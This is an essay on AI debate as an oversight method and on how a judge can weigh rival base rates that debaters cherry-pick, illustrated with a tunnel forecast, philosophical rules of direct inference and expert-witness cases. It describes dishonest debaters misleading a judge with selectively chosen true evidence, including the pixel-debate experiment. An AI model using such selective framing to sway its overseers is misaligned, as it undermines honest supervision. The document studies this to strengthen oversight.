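# Rival base rates in AI debate: how a judge can handle competing reference classes

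## AI debate, base rates and the judge's problem

In AI debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who decides which one wins. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI system, and usually knows less about the question than the debaters. Researchers study debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Someone who would not have found a flaw in an answer may still recognise it once a rival system points it out.

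Many of the questions people want to ask AI systems call for forecasts. A common piece of evidence for a forecast is a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in some group of past cases, called the reference class. Every event belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among them. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. It causes practical trouble in a debate because each side can look for the class that suits its case. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which AI debaters argued over rival reference classes, so most of the relevant evidence is indirect and comes from law, forecasting, economics and debates about other kinds of question.

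### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

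The judge also needs an instruction, and "AI safety via debate" suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The scheme's value depends on the paper's central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Where it holds, the hope is that training will push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, since a liar would keep losing. The trained system can then stop after step 2 and answer questions without a debate.

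"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters are strong, the way it ends is evidence about how all the others would have ended.

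Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes closer to a contest of base rates than the holiday example does. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one had to argue for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, up to six in total, to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else of the image. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. With six random pixels, the judge classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest program had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest program.

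A contest made up entirely of true, selectively chosen facts can still favour the honest side. Here, the honest side was helped by the fact that the image contained a fixed digit and every pixel was evidence about it. The lies that did succeed clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which meant an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Restricting which true facts debaters could show was enough to make certain falsehoods easy to defend.

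They also say that debate is useless for a question like whether a coin came up heads or tails when nobody ever reveals the coin. A forecast resembles the hidden coin in one respect, because the outcome does not exist yet when the judge has to decide, and the debaters can offer only evidence about it.

### Outside view, inside view and the Brier score

Forecasters call a forecast an inside view when it is built from the details of the case itself, such as the plan, the obstacles and the remaining steps. An outside view starts from the record of similar cases. LessWrong's reference page *Inside/Outside View* (2021) gives the example of a person with a project due in 30 days. She thinks she can do a fifth of the work each day, so her inside view is that she will finish in five days. She finished all her earlier projects just before the deadline, so her outside view is that this one will take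 about 30 days.

The case for the outside view comes largely from experiments on planning. The same page cites Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they correctly said they had finished it one day before the deadline, but they had not used this knowledge in their predictions.

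Forecasters often use the Brier score to compare forecasts after the event. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who define the outside view as forecasting from the statistics of past cases chosen because they resemble the present one "in relevant respects". Choosing the cases is easy for essays and deadlines, but the definition leaves open who should choose them and which respects are relevant.

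### Reference class tennis

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, argued about that gap for years while debating whether anyone can forecast the arrival of advanced AI from past cases. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, posted to a mailing list in October 2005, Yudkowsky (2005) held that an outside view needs past cases that are close to repeated draws from the same process, and that AI has none. He argued that people instead offer analogies, which they tend to pick after deciding on the answer. Hanson had proposed one reference class, predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented. Yudkowsky asked why the class should not instead be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

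Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that people nearly always find reasons to treat their own case as unique, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view tends to improve on them. He granted that the result may be biased if an analyst drops cases because he knows which way they would move it. Hanson meant this as a warning to analysts, but a debater whose only aim is to win has a strong incentive to drop such cases deliberately.

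Hanson made a forecast of this kind in his 2008 essay. He listed four past jumps to a faster rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) and inferred that after the next one the doubling time would be a week to a month, with only moderate advantages for whoever reached it first. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *The Outside View's Domain* with an invented dialogue in which Plato argues that life returns after death because waking returns after sleep. His opponent, Phaecrinon, points out that a candle burns down and does not relight. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with the cycles. Phaecrinon then asks what two people should do next when each finds a different class self-evident.

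Plato also has a good answer. He says that once arguments over reference classes are allowed, the manager of a software project will claim that his project belongs with the ones that were delivered on time. Both points seem right, but they conflict. Banning arguments about the class lets whoever names a class first determine the result, while allowing them lets every debater claim that this case is special.

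Hanson and Yudkowsky carried the wider dispute through a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book, and met for a debate in person in 2011. The name for their difficulty appears in a post of February 2010, where Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called it "reference class tennis". By then three classes were in play for the same event:

- A forum member writing as "taw" had put belief in a coming leap in machine intelligence among beliefs in the coming of a new world, with an alleged success rate of 0%.
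- Hanson had his list of growth transitions.
- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolutionary to human design, two cases in which anyone who expected things to go on as before would have been badly wrong.

He added that no outcome would settle the argument, because people could say afterwards that the event had resembled one set of cases and not the others.

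In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the conversation, and proposed that the two sides compare the track records of the abstractions behind their classes. Yudkowsky preferred to drop the labels, list the underlying events as bare facts, and ask how much can be inferred from them about the case at hand. Either approach would give a judge evidence to weigh, but not a rule for choosing the reference class.

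The phrase's meaning has since shifted a little. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, applies it to disputes over whether a particular example belongs in a class. In this report, it means an exchange in which each side responds to the other's base rate with one that favours its own conclusion.

A participant in another forum discussion used a bear to illustrate the problem. A bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are harmless, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are dangerous. Another participant joked that the vast majority of carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so even that class could suggest that a bear is safe. People aren't misled because they already know that bears are dangerous and choose the class to fit. A judge in a forecasting debate doesn't have that kind of knowledge, or there would be little need for the debate.

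### A tunnel with four base rates

In an invented example, debaters argue about whether a new rail tunnel will open on its announced date. They have access to the records of 400 past public projects. Each smaller group in the table is a subset of those 400.

| Reference class | Projects | Opened on time | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public projects | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Rail tunnels | 40 | 6 | 15% |
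| This contractor's projects | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| This contractor's rail tunnels | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The debater arguing Yes cites the contractor's record, 60%. The debater arguing No cites the record of rail tunnels, 15%. Both figures are accurate.

The debaters can go on for some time without either saying anything untrue. Yes points out that other contractors built 37 of the 40 tunnels. No replies that 17 of this contractor's 20 projects were not tunnels. Yes says that the contractor's rate for tunnels alone is 33%, more than double the general rate for tunnels. No answers that this figure rests on three projects, and that a single different result would have made it 0% or 67%. Each reply slightly weakens the one before it, but none fully answers it, the way news of an expedited passport removes a worry about passports.

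The central claim is hard to apply here because it compares the difficulty of lying with the difficulty of refuting a lie, and neither debater has lied. The No debater can check the Yes debater's figure of 12 out of 20 and will find it correct. If there is an error, it is in the step from "60% of this contractor's projects opened on time" to "this tunnel has a 60% chance of opening on time". Whether that step can be plainly wrong depends on whether the tunnel has one correct reference class, which philosophers dispute.

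Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and suggest telling the judge to penalize misleading conduct when the other debater exposes it. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it has been overstated. Under that rule, the Yes debater could still cite 60%, but would have to say how much weight to give it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work. Whether the central claim holds under such rules is a separate question from whether it holds in the basic game, where a debater can cite an accurate 60% without penalty.

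Irving and colleagues also worry about evidence that comes in several pieces. A debate follows one line of argument, while a forecast may need all four rows of the table at once. One remedy is for a debater to summarise the evidence and for the opponent to challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but are unsure about more complex cases. The four base rates do not combine that simply, because the classes overlap and the contractor's three tunnels appear in every row.

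The judge therefore has work to do that the debaters' accuracy does not do for her, and it comes in a natural order.

The judge has to check whether 12 of the contractor's 20 projects opened on time, and whether that count uses the same definition of "on time" as the count of 6 in 40 for tunnels. She cannot read 400 files herself, but a debater who disputes a total can direct her to a smaller group of projects, and eventually to a single one.

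The judge then has to choose one reference class or combine several. If she chooses one, she needs a reason that she would have accepted before seeing which side it helped. If she combines them, she needs weights, and a base rate from three tunnels should presumably get less weight than one from 400 projects.

Last, the judge has to decide who won, which depends on what the debaters were asked to argue. If they argued only Yes or No and she picks the likelier outcome, No wins whenever she puts the probability below one half, so she doesn't need a precise estimate. If they argued for specific probabilities, 60% against 15%, she has to decide which is more accurate. She can use the Brier score to do this before the outcome is known. If she puts the probability at *p*, a forecast *f* has an expected score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The second term is the same for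 both debaters, so the forecast closer to *p* has the better expected score, and the dividing line is halfway between them, at 37.5%. A judge who settles on 30% or 33% should therefore prefer the debater who said 15%, even though she thinks that figure is too low. If the tunnel opens late, 15% scores 0.0225 and 60% scores 0.36; if it opens on time, they score 0.7225 and 0.16. Either way, one debater will look like a much better forecaster, but a single outcome is very weak evidence of which one had the better reference class.

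## Whether an event has one correct reference class

The Yes debater uses the contractor's record to infer a 60% chance for the new tunnel. This is a direct inference, which means inferring the probability of a single case from a frequency in a class the case belongs to. The No debater makes the same kind of inference to reach 15%. Philosophers have proposed rules for direct inference since the nineteenth century. If one of these rules worked in every case, the judge could apply it to the records and ignore which class each debater prefers.

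The usual rule for choosing a reference class is to use the narrowest one for which reliable statistics exist. John Venn set out the main elements of this rule in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, gave the rule and the reference class problem their standard form in 1949.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Paul Thorn (2012), in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, splits Reichenbach's rule into two parts. First, a known rate in any class that contains the case is a provisional reason to adopt that rate as the probability. Second, a different rate in a narrower class that also contains the case cancels that reason. Suppose that 40% of dogs and 70% of dachshunds live at least twelve years, and that Flint is a dachshund. Dachshunds are the narrower class, so their rate cancels the reason to use 40%, and Flint's probability of living at least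 twelve years is 70%.

There is a good argument for preferring the narrower class. Thorn (2017), in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, shows that when the forecaster knows the relevant rates precisely, no other principled policy gives more accurate probabilities under any proper scoring rule. (A scoring rule, such as the Brier score, is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe.) For example, someone who gave each of the 40 past rail tunnels a 30% chance, the rate for all public projects, would have a Brier score of 0.15. Someone who gave each of them 15%, the rate for rail tunnels, would have a better score of 0.1275. This advantage depends on knowing the rate, though, and a forecaster who gives 33% for this contractor's future tunnels is estimating the rate from only three past tunnels.

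In the tunnel debate, Reichenbach's rule excludes the 30% because rail tunnels and this contractor's projects are both narrower classes than public projects in general. The narrowest class in the table is this contractor's rail tunnels, so the rule gives 33% if three projects count as reliable statistics. Three is probably too few. The new tunnel is not one of the 400 projects in the records, so each row is only a sample from a wider class that includes future projects.

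If the judge sets the 33% aside, she still has 15% and 60%. The two classes overlap and neither contains the other, so neither is the narrower one. Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion in such cases and collecting more data on the overlap. The judge can't collect more, because this contractor has built only three rail tunnels.

### Classes built around the case

The narrowest class contains only the new tunnel. Its rate will be 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which. Reichenbach's demand for reliable statistics excludes this class, but a debater can get around the demand by adding the 34 rail tunnels that opened late. The resulting class contains the new tunnel, is narrower than the class of rail tunnels, and has very reliable statistics, since at most one of its 35 members (under 3%) can open on time. In Thorn's version, the class consists of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before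 age twelve. He credits the philosopher Henry Kyburg with noticing the problem in 1961, and points out that anyone can build such a class for any case.

No sensible judge would accept the class, but it is harder to say what is wrong with it. Kyburg and another philosopher, John Pollock, said that it does not correspond to a "projectable" property, one that supports generalising from some cases to others, but they gave no test for which properties are projectable. Thorn offers one. Direct inference treats the case as a random draw from the class, which is reasonable only if the judge can't distinguish it from the other members in a way that bears on the outcome. Here she can, because she knows that the other 34 tunnels opened late and doesn't know that about the new one. Thorn therefore allows a rate only if someone could work it out without singling out the case.

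A debater can also make a class misleading by widening it. In an example that Thorn adapts from Pollock, at least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. So at least 9 out of 11 members of the class "birds or sea tortoises" can fly, but the high rate comes entirely from the birds. A naive direct inference from that rate would lead us to conclude that Herman, a sea tortoise, can probably fly.

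The No debater makes a milder form of this objection when he says that 17 of the contractor's 20 projects were not tunnels. It is milder because a contractor's managers and methods may carry over from a station to a tunnel, whereas the fact that birds have wings doesn't make a tortoise more likely to fly. Rules of direct inference can't determine how much carries over, because that depends on facts about construction.

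### Later rules applied to the tunnel

Wesley Salmon proposed in 1971 that direct inference should use the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no relevant feature divides it into parts with different rates. The weekday on which work began presumably makes no difference, so the judge has no reason to narrow the class to tunnels begun on a Tuesday.

If the judge takes the counts at face value, none of the three larger classes is homogeneous. Among rail tunnels, this contractor opened 1 of 3 on time and other contractors opened 5 of 37 (14%). Among this contractor's projects, 1 of 3 rail tunnels and 11 of 17 other projects (65%) opened on time. Salmon's rule then gives 33% again.

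But chance could easily produce differences like these. If three tunnels were drawn at random from the 40, there would be a 39% chance that at least one had opened on time. If three projects were drawn at random from the contractor's 20, there would be a 34% chance that at most one had. So the records can't show whether either class is homogeneous. They can't both be, because the contractor's rail tunnels would then need a long-run on-time rate of both 15% and 60%. Statistical model selection has methods for deciding when a difference is large enough to justify splitting a class.

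Under Kyburg's rule, the judge gives each class an interval in which its rate probably lies. A narrower class overrides a wider one unless the narrower class's interval contains the whole of the wider one's. In that case the narrower class is merely less informative, and the judge ignores it. The judge therefore ignores the class that contains only the new tunnel, because its interval runs from 0% to 100%.

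It also deals with the contractor's three rail tunnels. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from 26% to 35% for all public projects, 6% to 30% for rail tunnels, 36% to 81% for this contractor's projects and 1% to 91% for this contractor's rail tunnels. The last interval contains all the others, so the judge ignores that class. Rail tunnels and the contractor's projects each override public projects in general, but they conflict with each other. For a similar conflict between 40% and 60%, Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies in that range, citing work by Kyburg and Choh Man Teng. The same reasoning gives 15% to 60% for the tunnel, or 6% to 81% if the judge allows for sampling error. She can't tell from either interval whether the tunnel is more likely to open on time or late.

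Pollock called the second part of Reichenbach's rule "subset defeat". In his 1990 version, a narrower class overrides a wider one only if the two lead to inconsistent probabilities. If the judge accepts 33% as the contractor's rate for rail tunnels, it overrides the other three rates. If she accepts only that the rate is between 1% and 91%, that range is consistent with both 15% and 60%, so it overrides neither. Those two rates are inconsistent with each other, so they cancel out and she can draw no conclusion. Pollock later thought that a judge can often reach a conclusion in such cases.

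Thorn objects that Kyburg's and Pollock's rules can both leave out relevant information. Suppose 51% of all the balls in a company's urns are red, and someone takes a ball from an urn of 100. The judge then learns that 49 balls in that urn are white, so at most 51 are red. Both rules still give a 51% chance that the ball is red, because "somewhere from 0% to 51%" is less precise than 51% and consistent with it. But the judge now knows that the urn's share of red balls can't be above average and may be below it, so 51% is too high.

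Thorn instead asks whether the judge knows anything about the narrower class that she would not know about an arbitrary group of the same size from the wider class. If she does, she should use the rate she expects in the narrower class instead of the wider class's rate. By this test, the record of 1 in 3 would seem to override both 15% and 60%, since it is specific to the contractor's rail tunnels. She then has to work out what rate to expect from three cases. Thorn suggests in his 2017 paper that she can often estimate it from the wider class, which resembles shrinkage in statistics. In the tunnel debate, she has two wider classes to choose from, with rates of 15% and 60%. Christian Wallmann argues in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (2017) that both Thorn's method and Kyburg and Teng's lead to unreasonable probabilities.

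Unlike Reichenbach, Thorn thinks that a judge can get a single number from two overlapping classes even if she knows nothing about the overlap. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, does this by forming pairs. For the tunnel, the steps are:

1. Pair each of the 40 rail tunnels with each of the contractor's 20 projects, which gives 800 pairs.
2. Keep the pairs in which both projects opened on time (6 × 12 = 72) or both opened late (34 × 8 = 272).
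3. Treat the new tunnel as a pair made up of itself twice. Both halves must have the same outcome, so it belongs with the 344 pairs that remain.
4. Use the share of those pairs that opened on time, 72 out of 344, or about 21%.

The general formula for rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ is *r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)). Thorn argues that the class of pairs is more specific than either original class, so it takes priority over both. He also points out that the formula gives sensible results in simple cases. Rates of 40% and 60% give 50%, and a rate of 50% leaves the other rate unchanged.

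But the formula ignores the rate in the wider population, so its answers can be strange. Suppose that only 20% of all public projects opened on time, but 40% of rail tunnels and 40% of this contractor's projects did. Learning that the new project is a rail tunnel, or that this contractor is building it, should then make the judge more optimistic than she would be about an average project. Yet the formula gives 31%, which is lower than both 40% rates, because any rate below one half counts as evidence that the tunnel will be late.

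The table shows what the rules give for the new tunnel. The answer depends mainly on whether the judge treats 1 in 3 as a known rate.

| Rule | 1 in 3 counts as a known rate | 1 in 3 does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach: narrowest reliable class | 33% | No conclusion |
| Salmon: broadest homogeneous class | 33% | 15% or 60% if one of those classes is homogeneous, otherwise no conclusion |
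| Kyburg: intervals | 33% | 15% to 60% |
| Pollock (1990): subset defeat | 33% | No conclusion |
| Thorn: pairs | 33% | 21% |

### Hájek's argument that every theory has the problem

These rules all start from frequencies, so it may look as if a different account of probability would avoid the difficulty. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it would not. He went through the main alternatives and found a version of the reference class problem in each:

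- Classical accounts divide the possibilities into equally likely cases and count them, but there are several ways to divide them. If the cases are "on time" and "late", the tunnel has a probability of 1/2. If they are "early", "on the day" and "late", it has a probability of 2/3.
- On logical accounts, probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, so it changes with the evidence. The contractor's record supports one figure and the record of rail tunnels supports another.
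- Propensity accounts treat probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Someone still has to say whether the set-up is building a rail tunnel or building a rail tunnel with this contractor.
- For subjectivists, probability is a person's degree of belief. If they tell people to match their beliefs to known frequencies, they need to say which frequencies.

Some accounts of probability avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist who asks only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another can accept 15%, 60% or any other probability for the tunnel. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should use probability as a guide to what to believe or do. A judge has the same complaint against a debater who gives 60% as his personal probability without giving grounds for it.

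Not everyone accepts Hájek's argument. *The propensity theory* (2007), published in the same issue of *Synthese*, claims to solve the problem for propensities using work on causality. Thorn says that Hájek's doubts about direct inference rest on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version of it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees with Hájek and argues that the real question is which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief.

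Hájek separates two problems. The metaphysical one is what the true probability of the tunnel opening on time is. He thinks this question goes away if conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, is basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B, but Hájek reverses the order. The chance of opening on time is then 60% given that this contractor is doing the work, and 15% given that the project is a rail tunnel. These statements don't conflict, just as a town can be 60 km from one city and 15 km from another and have no single true distance.

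Hájek concedes that the other problem, the epistemological one of which of these probabilities someone should use, remains. The judge still has to decide what to condition on. If she conditions on everything she knows about the tunnel, which is the natural choice, she is back to the contractor's three rail tunnels or to a class with only one member. His proposal does give her a reason to ask debaters what they are conditioning on. If a debater has to say "60%, given that this contractor is doing the work", she can more easily see that he has left out the fact that the project is a tunnel.

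### The view that there is no problem

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Benedikt Höltgen (2026) agrees that events have no true probabilities but concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". The paper treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a procedure that turns the description into a number. Using a base rate is a very simple method, in which the description is a reference class and the procedure is to look up its rate. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure presumably based on data about women with a particular gene mutation. Höltgen thinks it was right to call this her own risk, provided everyone understands that the figure depends on the method.

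On this view, probabilities are for predicting how many events in a set will occur. Forecasts are calibrated on a set if they add up to that number. A forecast of 15% for each of the 40 past rail tunnels adds up to 6, the number that opened on time, and 60% for each of the contractor's 20 projects adds up to 12. Höltgen proves that someone whose forecasts are calibrated on sets of events that matter equally to her can correctly predict how well a policy will turn out overall, without knowing which events will happen. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so people can choose the method that suits the set they care about.

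This is convincing for people who have such a set. A bank that lends to this contractor for every project may want forecasts that are calibrated on the contractor's projects, while a rail regulator may want them calibrated on rail tunnels. They can use different probabilities for the new tunnel without either making a mistake. But the judge has one tunnel, which belongs to both sets. If she asks which set matters, Yes will say the contractor's projects and No will say rail tunnels, which repeats their original argument.

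Höltgen accepts that a few high-stakes decisions are a hard case, because it is too much to assume calibration on such a small set. He says that good past calibration still gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to trust a single forecast. He supports this with a mathematical limit on how often samples mislead. Suppose that a method's forecasts are on average 20 percentage points too high across a population. The share of samples of size *d* in which the average error looks smaller than 5 points is less than exp(−*d* × 0.15² / 2). This limit is about 0.4% for samples of 500. For samples the size of the reference classes in the tunnel debate, it is 64% (40 projects), 80% (20 projects) and 97% (3 projects). The true shares may be much lower, but the limit is too weak to justify much trust in classes this small. It also assumes an unbiased sample, which a debater who looked through several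 classes and picked the most favourable one has not provided.

Höltgen's view is more useful to whoever writes the rules for debates. He recommends evaluating policies rather than single decisions. Someone who runs thousands of forecasting debates can set a policy for choosing reference classes in advance and later check whether the forecasts were calibrated across all the debates. Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, likewise argue that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, although statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case.

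### What a judge can use

A judge can reject a class if finding its rate requires treating the case separately from the other members, as with a class made up of the new tunnel and all the late tunnels. She can also reject a class like "birds or sea tortoises", whose rate comes from members that have nothing relevant in common with the case. She can set aside a wide class when a narrower class containing the case has a different, reliable rate. In the tunnel debate, this removes the 30% rate, which neither debater was relying on.

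The rules conflict or give no answer on the remaining choice between 15% and 60%. In a plain Yes-or-No debate, the judge may not need to settle it, because 15%, 21%, 33% and the rejected 30% all favour No. Only the contractor's overall record, at 60%, favours Yes. She can therefore ask the debater arguing Yes why that record should count for more than the record of rail tunnels, and decide for No if he has no good answer.

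The rules also take the list of classes as given. Suppose Yes had found 70% among rail tunnels begun in election years. That class is narrower than rail tunnels, and it doesn't single out the new tunnel. If it has enough members, a judge following Reichenbach's rule would prefer it, whether Yes thought of it first or after trying a hundred others.

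## How accurate base rates can mislead, and how to notice

A debater who looks through a hundred classes will usually find one that suits him. Suppose he tries a hundred features unrelated to punctuality, each of which picks out ten of the 400 public projects. Overall, 30% of the projects opened on time, so any one group of ten has about a 5% chance of containing six or more that did. The chance that at least one of the hundred groups contains six or more is about 99%. He can then accurately tell the judge that at least 60% of the projects in his class opened on time.

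### Five choices that move a base rate

A debater can choose other things besides the width of the class. The table shows four of them by adding invented details to the tunnel example. Every figure in the table is accurate within the example.

| Choice | What a debater can cite | What another choice gives | What the judge can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the class | This contractor's projects: 12 of 20 (60%) | This contractor's rail tunnels: 1 of 3 (33%). All public projects: 120 of 400 (30%) | How many classes did you check? What are the rates in the next wider and next narrower ones? |
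| Time window | The contractor's last 5 projects: 4 of 5 (80%) | Its last 10 projects: 5 of 10 (50%) | Why does the window start there? What is the rate if it starts a little earlier or later? |
| Definition of the outcome | Rail tunnels that opened by the last revised date: 22 of 40 (55%) | Rail tunnels that opened by the date first announced: 6 of 40 (15%) | Is this the definition that will settle our question? |
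| Unit counted | The contractor's last 5 projects: 4 of 5 (80%) | Four of the five were stations on one metro line and opened on the same day. Counting the line once: 1 of 2 (50%) | Did any of these cases succeed or fail together? |
| Missing cases | Projects the contractor finished: 12 of 20 (60%) | The same projects plus five it abandoned: 12 of 25 (48%) | How did a case get into these records? What happened to the ones that started but aren't there? |

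The last row matters most for this debate because the contractor's overall record was the only class that favoured Yes, and adding five abandoned projects lowers its rate below one half.

A debater can also combine these choices. With three options for each of the five, he has 243 possible base rates. Some of them will be well justified. If the contractor replaced its managers five projects ago, its last five projects may well be the best guide. The judge should ask whether that reason would still have been good if those projects had gone badly.

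Some of the judge's questions have answers that are easier to check than others. Only the debater knows how many reference classes he tried, and he can give a false number. But his opponent can use the same records to calculate the rate over a slightly longer window, and has a strong incentive to do so if the result would weaken the debater's case.

Missing cases are harder to spot because the count doesn't show that they were left out. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) discusses the business book *Good to Great*, in which Jim Collins selected 11 companies that had done exceptionally well on the stock market for 15 years. He looked for what set them apart from comparison companies and suggested that other firms could become great by doing the same. A debater could accurately say that all 11 had beaten the market, but Collins chose them because they had. Over the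 nearly 20 years after the book came out, the 11 companies did slightly worse than average. A useful base rate would have to include every company that had the features Collins identified, including the failures.

### Expert witnesses and their comparison groups

In some American courts, the choice of reference class and time window in expert evidence can affect whether a person goes free. Twenty states, Washington DC and the federal system allow the authorities to detain certain sexual offenders after their prison sentences end, if a mental illness or abnormality makes them especially likely to reoffend. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes how experts assess that risk, often with the Static-99R, a scale that gives each offender a score. To turn the score into a probability, an expert looks up what share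 of offenders with the same score in a comparison sample reoffended.

Experts had four of these samples to choose from. The scale's developers told them to use the one that most closely matched the offender, and acknowledged that this takes professional judgement. Two experts who agree on an offender's score can therefore report different rates, both accurate, if one compares him with a routine sample of offenders and the other with a high-risk sample.

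*Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 experts who carry out these assessments. Experts who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour routine samples and five-year rates, while those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to favour high-risk samples and ten-year rates. For any one group, the ten-year rate can't be lower than the five-year rate, because everyone who reoffends within five years has also reoffended within ten. Defence experts were also more likely to report confidence intervals and the scale's classification accuracy, which draw attention to the estimate's uncertainty.

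The difference in samples may partly explain the difference in time windows. According to a newsletter from SAARNA, the scale developers' organisation, the older figures for routine samples covered only five years because too few people in those samples had reoffended to give credible ten-year estimates. Until updated figures provided a ten-year rate in 2021, an expert who sincerely thought the routine sample was the best match had none to report.

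The survey can't show why experts' choices favor the side they work for. Working for one side may change how an expert sees a case. Lawyers may also hire experts who already prefer the samples that help them, so every expert could be giving an opinion she held before she was hired. Chevalier and colleagues accept that either or both could be happening. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign experts to sides at random.

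Experts who worked for state agencies tended to choose samples between those chosen by the two sides, although their reporting practices as a whole were closer to the prosecution's. They were also more likely than the other experts to say that choosing a sample was at least somewhat difficult. If the choice really is difficult, a judge should be suspicious of an expert who presents it as obvious.

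The judge doesn't need to know whether bias or hiring explains the pattern to ask what the same score would mean with the other samples and over the other period. She would probably learn less by asking the experts whether they are biased. Chevalier and colleagues, as quoted by Palo Alto University, say most experts believe that they themselves are objective and only others are biased. *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised Use and Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Evaluations*, a survey about another test used in these cases, also found signs of allegiance to one side and a "bias blind spot".

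### Why a wrong reading can beat the true one

Experts and debaters usually explain why their reference class is the right one, and a judge may find the explanation convincing even when it is wrong. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of model persuasion describes when this happens. In their theory, everyone sees the same data, and a persuader can't change the data but can propose a model for interpreting it. The model states how probable the data would have been in each possible state of the world. The audience adopts the model that fits the data best and then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

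The fit of a model is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over what the audience believed beforehand:

fit = sum over all states *s* of prior(*s*) × P(data | *s*, model)

In one of their examples, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor thought every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. In truth, a single rate, θ, applies to all five companies. The probability of this exact sequence is then ∫(1 − θ)²θ³dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%, and the investor should give the next company a 4/7, or 57%, chance of success.

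A persuader who wants the investor's money says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. On this reading, the probability of the sequence is ∫(1 − θ)²dθ × ∫θ³dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%, and the predicted chance of success rises to 80%. The false reading makes the sequence five times as probable as the true one does, so the investor adopts it.

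The persuader's reading wins because he has already seen the record. Under the true reading, the order of successes and failures is luck, so any particular order has a low probability. The persuader can put the break exactly where the luck changed. A longer record can help him because it offers more places to put a break.

Measuring fit in this way penalises needless complexity. After two failures in a row, a single rate has a fit of 1/3, and a separate rate for each company has a fit of only 1/4. But it doesn't penalise a debater for choosing where to put the break after looking at the data. The contractor in the tunnel debate, for example, opened 7 of its first 10 projects on time, then 1 of the next 5, then 4 of the last 5. If the Yes debater claims that things changed only once, just before the last five, his story fits slightly worse than a constant rate, but if he says that the firm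 started well, went through a bad patch and recovered, it fits 2.2 times better. A judge who went by fit, and started from the same even prior as the investor, would then put the contractor's chance of finishing on time at 71% instead of 59%.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the same pattern in financial advice. In January 2019, two analysts saw different shapes in Amazon's share price. One recommended buying and the other betting on a fall. On the "buy" reading, the price tends to bounce back from a certain level, which the analyst could choose after seeing the prices. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the data are four times as probable on this reading as on the standard view that prices move at random.

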